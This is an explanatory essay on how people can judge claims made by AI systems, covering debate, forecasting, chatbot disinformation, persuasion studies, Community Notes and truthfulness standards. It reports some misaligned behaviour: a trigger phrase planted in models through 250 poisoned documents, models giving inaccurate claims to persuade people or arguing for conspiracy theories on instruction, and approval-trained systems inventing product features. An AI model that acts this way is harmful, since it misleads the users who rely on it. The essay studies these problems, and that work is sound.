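Most claims outside mathematics can't be written as theorems. Deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion takes judgement, and readers who can't judge for themselves usually rely on an expert.

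Ordinary peer review is a weak test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore tried a stricter method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

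One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

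In the second paper, an expert caught a faulty inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's original authors, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every measurement in the paper were accurate.

Replication, in which someone repeats a study to see whether the result holds, may not expose the faults that reviewers find. The agents' code could reproduce the results in their papers, so another researcher who ran it would presumably get the same numbers. But the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and the conclusions, and running the same code would repeat those faults. A replication with new data has a better chance of exposing them.

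The record of the agents' own AI reviewers is only weak evidence that AI could replace expert reviewers. They raised many of the experts' objections and never accepted a draft, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

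The experiment was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers found similar failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. Each review took an expert days, so reviewing 722 manuscripts this way would occupy a whole field for a long time.

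Sometimes outsiders can't see the work at all. OpenAI says a model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and won't publish it yet. Until the proof is published, everyone else has to rely on those five physicists and on OpenAI's choice of them.

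### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A false conclusion needs at least one false step, and an honest opponent only has to find that step.

Suppose one model claims 12,210 people crossed the Channel in the first half of 2026 and another claims 11,884. The judge doesn't have time to add up 181 daily counts, so she asks each model to split its total between the first and second halves of the period. Their figures must differ for at least one half, since otherwise their totals would match. She picks a half where the figures differ, asks the models to split it again, and repeats the process. After at most eight rounds, she reaches a single day on which their figures differ, and she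 can look up that day's count to see whether either figure is false.

Many arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest model can build a long argument with a flaw that its opponent can't locate, even if the opponent can tell the conclusion is false. The judge may also prefer the better speaker.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. The models are now old, but the experiment is good evidence that debate can help someone who lacks information. It is weaker evidence that debate can help someone who has all the information but can't follow it, which is the usual position of a reader facing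 an advanced proof.

Later experiments support this. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, as on mathematics and logic questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged COVID-19 claims about 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI system.

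Andrea Wynn and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of models discussing a question sometimes became less accurate, because models changed correct answers to match the others. Debate avoids this by assigning each side a position to defend, but one model must then argue for a falsehood as persuasively as it can.

### Scoring predictions

A reader who can't follow an economist's model can still check whether its forecasts come true. The same test works for an AI system if it states probabilities before the outcome is known and someone scores them afterwards, for instance with the Brier score. The questions have to be about the future, because the system may have learned the outcomes of past events in training or could find them through a web search.

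A short record of predictions is weak evidence of how well calibrated a system is. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns an 80% probability to each of 20 independent events, the share that happen will typically differ from 80% by about 9 percentage points through chance alone. With 100 events, the typical difference falls to about 4 points.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how accurately models and people forecast future events. In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081. An early version of GPT-4 had scored 0.131, and the institute projected at the time that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup,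 another forecasting competition, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants.

These are good records on the kinds of questions used in such tests, but they don't show how well the same system would predict the result of a drug trial. In a 2022 tournament, human superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists this among the advances that preceded OpenAI's release. Both estimates were far too low, and the superforecasters' excellent record elsewhere gave them no advantage. One event can't show who forecasts AI better in general, but it suggests that skill depends partly on knowing how fast a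 particular field changes, which a record from another field doesn't measure.

Many claims, such as the claim that an unchecked proof is correct, have no set date by which they will be settled. A developer could still make the correctness of proofs testable by attaching a probability to each one. If OpenAI had done this for its manuscripts, later Lean proofs and withdrawals would gradually show whether the results given lower probabilities were wrong more often.

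### What each method leaves to trust

These methods change what a reader has to trust, but none removes the need for trust. Someone who can't read Lean relies on the people who compared the formal statement with the informal one. This takes much less trust than accepting 17 million lines written by a model, because many specialists can inspect one short statement and would gain credit for finding a mistake in it.

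| Method | Claims it suits | What a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematical theorems, and properties of software that someone can state exactly | The translation into formal language, the axioms and the checker |
| Expert review and replication | Research that specialists have the time and access to examine | The experts' competence, care and impartiality |
| Debate | Disputes that the debaters can narrow to a point the judge can check | The honest debater's ability to find the flaw, and the judge's resistance to rhetoric |
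| Prediction | Claims with a clear outcome within a useful time | The recorded outcomes, and the similarity of the new question to those already scored |

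## How do information networks turn statements into shared belief?

A false claim does more harm when people repeat it to one another, websites copy it, and AI systems retrieve it or learn it in training. An information network is a group of people, institutions and machines linked by the messages they pass on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that such networks have no natural tendency to spread the truth.

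### Harari's argument

Harari defines information as whatever connects separate points into a network, whether or not it represents anything. A marching song represents nothing, but it keeps soldiers in step. In his view, the Bible is wrong about the origins of human populations and the causes of epidemics, yet it has connected billions of people. He still thinks some accounts are more truthful than others, though none captures every aspect of reality.

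Yuval Noah Harari thinks that people cooperate in large numbers because they share stories. Nobody can know more than a few hundred people well, but billions can know the same story, and it doesn't have to be accurate. For example, a pigeon called Cher Ami is famous for saving an American battalion in the First World War by carrying a message that gave its position. The historian Frank Blazich found that headquarters had learned the position about twenty minutes before the message arrived, and that nothing proves Cher Ami was the bird that carried it. But the story was good publicity for the army, and journalists and film-makers added to it. Even survivors of the battalion came to accept the popular version, so anyone who checked the story with them might only have heard that version repeated.

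According to Harari, a network needs both truth and order. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, he gives the example of an atomic bomb. A team that ignores physics can't build one, but neither can a brilliant physicist working alone. She needs miners, engineers, builders and farmers, and the ideology that motivates them can be false. Harari thinks order usually matters more than truth in holding a society together.

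Yuval Noah Harari rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that more information leads to more truth, and truth to wisdom and power. Finding the truth takes a lot of resources, and the result is often complicated and painful, while fiction takes few resources and can be as simple and pleasing as its author likes. His main historical example, quoted in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025), is that printing helped to spread the belief in a worldwide conspiracy of satanic witches. The witch hunts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people. He concludes that truth tends to lose a completely free contest unless institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts devote resources to finding it.

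### Is money a fiction?

Harari also argues that shared stories create things such as laws, nations and currencies, which have great power within a network but no meaning outside it. He told Bruce Edwards in *Humankind’s Comparative Advantage* (2024) that money is "a story, a fiction".

The word "fiction" is misleading here. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* (2024) summarises the philosopher's view that a piece of paper counts as money because people collectively recognise it as money. But as Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact* (1995) points out, it isn't just someone's opinion that the paper in her pocket is money. "This is a £10 note" is true, and a person who learns where the note's value comes from can go on spending it, whereas someone who learns what Blazich found has to give up part of the story about the pigeon.

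This difference matters for evaluating claims, because repetition can make some claims true. Leezenberg (2011) notes that hyperinflation can result when people stop believing in the value of money. Similarly, if chatbots told enough customers that a bank was about to fail, the customers might withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. But Gemini's figure for Channel arrivals would still be wrong however many people repeated it.

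### Does truth tend to lose?

The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* criticizes Harari for defining information so widely that it includes a piece of string tied between two glasses. The objection is fair, but his main argument is about which statements spread, so it would be just as strong or weak if "information" meant only statements.

The same review challenges his account of the 2016–17 violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Harari holds Facebook's algorithms partly responsible because they learned to promote outrage without being ordered to. The Spectator replies that experts generally give Facebook a smaller role, and that people at the company chose not to change the algorithm or hire enough moderators. Harari also puts most of the blame on humans, so they disagree mainly about whether the software deserves any. Other critics object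 to his use of history. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* accuses him of passing over inconvenient details about Rome, and a review quoted by The Week mentions his "taste for provocative simplifications".

Research on social media gives his central claim some support. In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false stories on Twitter were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and that true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. But the study covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which are a small and unusual share of what people read. Spreading faster also doesn't make false stories common. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

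The witch hunts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Although more information did not prevent the error, it did not make the error permanent. Witch trials died out across most of Europe in the eighteenth century, while printers produced more and more books.

Harari traces the idea that more speech is the remedy for false speech to the American judge Louis Brandeis. In 1927, Brandeis attached a condition to this remedy: "If there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". Whether there is time depends on how fast a false claim spreads and how fast a correction follows.

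### Judging a practice by the beliefs it produces

Harari says it is often more important to ask how well information connects people than whether it is true. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman instead judged a social practice, such as a voting rule or a way of reporting news, by whether it gives people more true beliefs about questions that interest them. A person's score on a question is her confidence in the true answer, from 0 to 1, and the value of a practice is the average change it produces in that score.

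Suppose ten voters are each 50% confident of the correct deadline for a postal ballot. They ask a chatbot, which raises nine voters' confidence to 90% but misleads the tenth, whose confidence falls to 10%. Average confidence in the correct deadline rises from 0.5 to (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82, so using the chatbot has a value of +0.32. By this measure, a propaganda ministry that unites a country around a falsehood does badly, no matter how much order it creates.

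An average can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose ten people each ask a chatbot the same ten questions, and ten of the hundred answers are wrong. If each question misleads a different person, the other nine can correct that person's mistake, but if all ten people get the same wrong answer to one question, none of them can correct the others. Goldman's average is the same in both cases, as long as the answers change people's confidence by the same amounts.

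### A model of belief in a network

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that the links between people can affect whether a group finds the truth. He used a model from economics that can be applied to doctors comparing two drugs. The old drug cures 50% of patients, and the new one cures either 60% or 40%, but nobody knows which.

1. Each doctor starts with some confidence that the new drug is better.
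2. A doctor who is more than 50% confident gives the new drug to ten patients. The others keep using the old drug and produce no evidence about the new one.
3. Each doctor reports her results to the doctors she is linked to.
4. All the doctors update their confidence using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A cure is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the new drug is the better one, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is the worse one. So *s* cures and *f* failures multiply a doctor's odds by

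1.5^(*s* − *f*)

Suppose the new drug is better, and Anna, Ben and Carla are each 60% confident that it is (odds of 1.5). Anna and Ben each cure four of their ten patients, and Carla cures six of hers. If all three share their results, they see 14 cures and 16 failures. Their odds fall to 1.5 × 1.5⁻² = 0.67, a confidence of 40%. They all return to the old drug, and since nobody is testing the new one, no later evidence can correct them. The chance of results this bad or worse in 30 patients is about 10%.

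If Carla had not heard from the others, her odds would have risen to 1.5 × 1.5² = 3.4, a confidence of 77%. She would have kept using the new drug, and her later results could have changed Anna's and Ben's minds. Zollman found that groups in which everyone shares with everyone tend to agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

He later compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954, Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. However, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the benefit of having fewer links appears only for hard problems, such as telling two similar drugs apart with few patients. On easier problems, sharing everything does little harm and saves time.

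O'Connor and James Weatherall describe a version with a propagandist in *The Misinformation Age* (2019). The propagandist reports only real results but chooses which ones to share. Even if the new drug is better, about one in six groups of ten patients will have four cures or fewer. If the maker of the old drug shows a doctor three groups with four cures each and hides the rest, her confidence that the new drug is better falls from 60% to about 12%. Every result she has seen is accurate, so checking them one by one would not expose the deception.

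A chatbot could have a similar effect to full sharing, because it can give thousands of people the same summary of the evidence at once. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that people who receive reliable answers may stop examining the reasons for them, but doesn't measure this risk. In the model, this would be like doctors no longer testing the new drug themselves.

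### When everyone asks the same source

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 51 to 101 ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If all 101 people instead copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, because there is only one independent opinion.

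Fewer than 101 copiers can cause most of this damage. The table shows how often the majority is right when some people copy a chatbot and the others decide for themselves with 60% accuracy.

| People who copy the chatbot | Majority right, if the chatbot is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 11 | 91% | 98% |
| 21 | 71% | 93% |
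| 41 | 60% | 90% |
| 101 | 60% | 90% |

With 41 copiers, the chatbot's answer almost always wins, even though 60 people still think for themselves. In the right-hand column, each person has a good reason to copy the chatbot, because doing so raises her chance of being right from 60% to 90%. But this copying makes the majority less accurate.

The calculation overstates the danger in some ways. Real people are never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers, and a chatbot can give different answers to different users. Spreading the questions over several chatbots would only partly reduce the danger, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

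### False pages written for chatbots

If many people rely on a few systems, someone who wants to spread a falsehood can target the systems instead of the people. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers, so researchers suspected that its intended targets were search engines and language models.

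In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reputable sources have published little on a subject. The two results are compatible because NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread and worded some of its prompts to invite the falsehood. The network probably has a minor influence on ordinary answers and a larger one on answers about obscure claims that nobody has refuted.

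False pages could also affect a model through its training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for small models and for larger ones trained on far more text. But nothing else in the training data showed the models how to respond to that phrase, so getting a model to repeat a falsehood that thousands of pages contradict would presumably take many more documents.

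A web page can also mislead a chatbot even if it wasn't written for chatbots. Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It cited a fake news article of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

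### AI text as a source

AI systems also write many of the pages that people and other systems read. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American newspaper articles. Whether or not it is true, this text can make a claim look better supported than it is. If a chatbot makes a mistake, a website publishes it and a second chatbot cites the website, a reader sees two sources for a claim that has no evidence.

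The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how long such errors can last. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced it to scanned papers from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from two neighbouring columns. It later appeared in some Iranian papers, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. Language models learned the phrase and reproduced it, so a scientist who uses a model to write or translate a paper can put it back into the literature, where later models may learn it.

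An encyclopedia written by AI could spread errors more widely, because people and AI systems use encyclopedias to check facts. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with nearly 900,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Researchers at Cornell found that, compared with Wikipedia, it more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answering just over a dozen questions. One answer repeated details about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false.

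Harari predicts that connected computers will create "inter-computer realities", similar to the shared stories of human networks. A small example is when one company's model writes a false biography and another company's model cites it. The biography stays false no matter how many systems accept it, unlike a currency, which has value because people accept it.

### Training on AI text

For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare information disappears first, because a sample of a model's output may not contain it, and the next model then cannot learn it. Obscure facts are therefore most at risk, and models already make the most mistakes about them.

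The experiment replaced most or all of the human text in each generation, whereas developers can keep the old text and add to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024. In a simple statistical model, if each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is about *n* times the original error. If the new data are added to the old, each generation *i* contributes only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, and the total stays below

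1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error. The result makes a general collapse much less likely. It gives less comfort about particular falsehoods, because keeping the old text doesn't remove a false biography that AI systems have copied onto hundreds of new pages.

### Before and after a fact check

Retrieval lets chatbots pick up corrections as well as errors. Full Fact measured both in a test it reported in August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models the question just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

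In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. The published list has 33 entries from before the articles came out, some covering several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. The other six entries are from after publication, and in five a model repeated its earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

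Several corrections clearly came from the fact checks, because the chatbots cited those fact checks. After publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right, but two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Full Fact listed the errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the list.

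OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used programming interfaces rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after hearing from Full Fact, when articles refuting the claims were probably already online, so it is weak evidence of how the website would have answered someone who asked earlier.

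NewsGuard found the same pattern before the American elections of November 2026. In late October, a video that was probably altered with AI showed a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. UA.News reports that Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, NewsGuard tested the three tools again, and they referred to the fact checks. Microsoft said that reliable information had been scarce at first.

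One video is a very small sample, but both tests suggest that chatbots are least reliable in the hours or days before anyone publishes a refutation. This is also when people are most likely to ask about a new rumour. A voter who asked on the first day would not see the corrected answer unless she asked again.

### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can also argue with someone who doubts a claim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most persuasive setup raised people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

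The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but this made them less accurate. About 30% of the checkable claims from the most persuasive setup were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. These figures don't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones.

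In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The same ability can reduce false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

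Whether an AI system strengthens or weakens a belief depends on its instructions. In a 2026 preprint, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 people who were unsure about them. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief as much when told to argue for a theory as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version had similar effects. People also rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy.

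Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, and it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This suggests that truth has an advantage in an argument if both sides have to stick to the facts, but the people who run a chatbot decide whether it has to do so.

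## Who corrects errors and settles disputed claims?

A company that tells its chatbot to use only accurate information needs a way to decide which information is accurate, as does a court, an encyclopedia, or a government that buys AI systems. Harari may be right that falsehoods prevail unless institutions devote resources to finding the truth, but an institution that decides what is true can make mistakes, and people with other aims can take it over.

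### Wikipedia and the fact-checkers

Wikipedia's volunteer editors avoid much of this problem by judging whether a reliable source supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true. Under the site's verifiability rule, a claim belongs in an article only if a reliable source has published it, so that readers can check it. For example, a novelist who knows what inspired her book can't correct the article about it from memory, but she can tell a newspaper, and an editor can then cite the interview. Two editors who disagree about a fact can often still agree on whether a source states it.

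The rule keeps articles faithful to their sources but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. If every reputable source repeats a mistake, the article will probably repeat it too. For example, an article about the pigeon Cher Ami written before Frank Blazich's research would presumably have credited the bird with saving the battalion. The rule also gives power to the people who decide which sources are reliable. On Wikipedia they do this in public discussions, and each article has a record of its changes, so anyone can see who removed a claim and reopen the question.

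Professional fact-checkers rule on whether claims are true, and they seek trust by publishing their evidence. Full Fact put its 22 questions, benchmark answers and full analysis of the chatbots in an appendix to its report, so a company that disputes a verdict can point to the reference answer it thinks is wrong. Full Fact also argues for independent audits, citing the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that auditors can't be people embedded within the companies.

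Published evidence hasn't persuaded everyone that fact-checkers are fair. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. A small staff of experts also can't keep up with everything people post. Meta has since replaced outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, a method that Twitter (now X) began testing in January 2021.

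### How Community Notes chooses a note

On X, volunteers called contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. At first, Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", but an organised group could exploit this rule by voting together. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the vote with a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

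predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a baseline, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own term, the approval that nothing else in the formula explains.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, a rater's viewpoint closely follows political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive on the right.

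Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right have a viewpoint of 1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 80% | 90% |
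| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note's own term, *i*ₙ | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For Note B, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the one rater on the right. Shared politics explains most of the note's support. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if the note's own term was at least 0.40, counted it as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and sought more ratings for anything between those thresholds. Note A would therefore appear and Note B would not, although Note B would have passed the old 84% rule.

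The example leaves out a penalty on large values that applies when the software fits the formula. The penalty is five times as heavy on a note's own term as on the viewpoint terms, so the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint as far as it can. A note's own term can be high only if people with different viewpoints find the note helpful.

The note's own term therefore measures appeal across a political divide rather than truth. A false note could pass if people on both sides share the misconception, and a correct note could fail if one side rejects a well-established fact. The 2022 version also left out ratings from people whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This helps exclude careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude someone who is often right when most people are wrong.

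### Accuracy, speed and coverage

In Twitter's own tests, people who saw a note the model had chosen were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post, and notes reduced likes and retweets by 25–34%. These results don't show that the notes were true, because a persuasive false note could have the same effects. A 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues is better evidence of accuracy. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), Allen's team found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Health agencies and journals have published a great deal about vaccines, so notes on less documented subjects may be less accurate.

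Miller and colleagues also cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But most notes never appear. Of the human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, contributors approved 10.4%, rejected 9.0%, and left about four-fifths undecided. Some of the undecided notes were probably unnecessary. Others may have been correct, but the two sides disagreed on them, so readers of those posts saw no correction.

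Notes can also arrive late. X gives AI note writers lists of posts for which users have requested notes. In June 2026, the typical post was about three hours old when it reached the longest list and about ten hours old when it reached the shortest, which contains the posts with the most requests.

Professional fact-checkers are still needed alongside Community Notes. Miller and colleagues summarise research that found community notes are faster than professional fact checks but tend to build on them when a misleading claim is already common.

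### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, which contributors rate the same way as human-written ones. The largest system is the Community Writer, which uses versions of the chatbot Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor ratings early. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so AI and human writers mostly covered different posts. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of newly approved notes from all writers rose by 86%.

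Miller and colleagues have an interest in these figures, because they work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also makes Grok. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested their own system from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for the human notes), and the scoring penalises notes with few ratings.

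To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. In the full set of ratings, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and it shrank faster on the right. It was largest on subjects such as health, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

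Neither study checked whether the AI notes were true. SpaceXAI trained one version of the Community Writer's model on what contributors had previously found helpful, and other models filter out drafts that contributors would probably reject. Training on approval taught the shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* to claim features that products didn't have. Contributors are harder to please than shoppers because they come from opposing sides and can open the sources, but the system still learns what convinces them. If contributors ask Grok to check a note that Grok wrote, it may repeat the note's mistake.

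Since February 2026, X has given AI a larger part in drafting Community Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how Grok drafts some notes and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI systems' work could eventually disappear. Community Notes still depends on human review, because AI-drafted notes appear only after enough people have rated them helpful.

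### Standards against negligent falsehoods

Wikipedia, fact-checkers and Community Notes mostly work by correcting statements after someone has made them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes standards for the AI systems that make the statements. A standard against lying would require evidence of what a system believes, which researchers still can't establish with confidence. It would also give developers a reason to build systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. A standard against harmful falsehoods would require someone to trace the harm, which is slow and expensive.

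They therefore propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as "unacceptably likely to be false". Gemini's figure of 12,210 Channel arrivals would probably count, because most other chatbots gave the right number. So would an invented birthday, since the system could have said it didn't know. A claim that all the evidence supported at the time would not count, even if it later turned out to be false. The standard could become stricter as systems improve.

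Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could apply a truthfulness standard. Certifiers would test a system before release. They would need extensive access and some guarantee that the company releases the system they tested. Adjudicators would rule on challenged statements after release, and would need a record of what the system said and in what context. Other organisations could try to get released systems to say false things and publish the results, as Full Fact and NewsGuard now do.

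Any such institution could become a censor. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and explain how a milder version might develop. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators who make biased rulings. Later adjudicators might follow those rulings as precedents, or use AI systems that the earlier ones approved, so the bias would long outlast the people who introduced it. Honest adjudicators could do similar damage by treating the accepted view of their time as final.

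They reply that rules for AI speech will probably develop anyway, so people should design them carefully. AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the adjudicators would probably consider it false. Adjudicators should rely on evidence rather than precedent and revise their rulings when the evidence changes. Several separate adjudicating bodies would be harder for one group to control, but adding bodies also makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

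The caveats would prevent the worst kind of censorship, because people could still hear the rejected view. But adjudicators would decide which statements need a caveat, and a caveat on a true claim could stop people from believing it. The proposal seems safest for plain errors that people of any political view can check, such as a wrong deadline.

### Truth as a condition of sale

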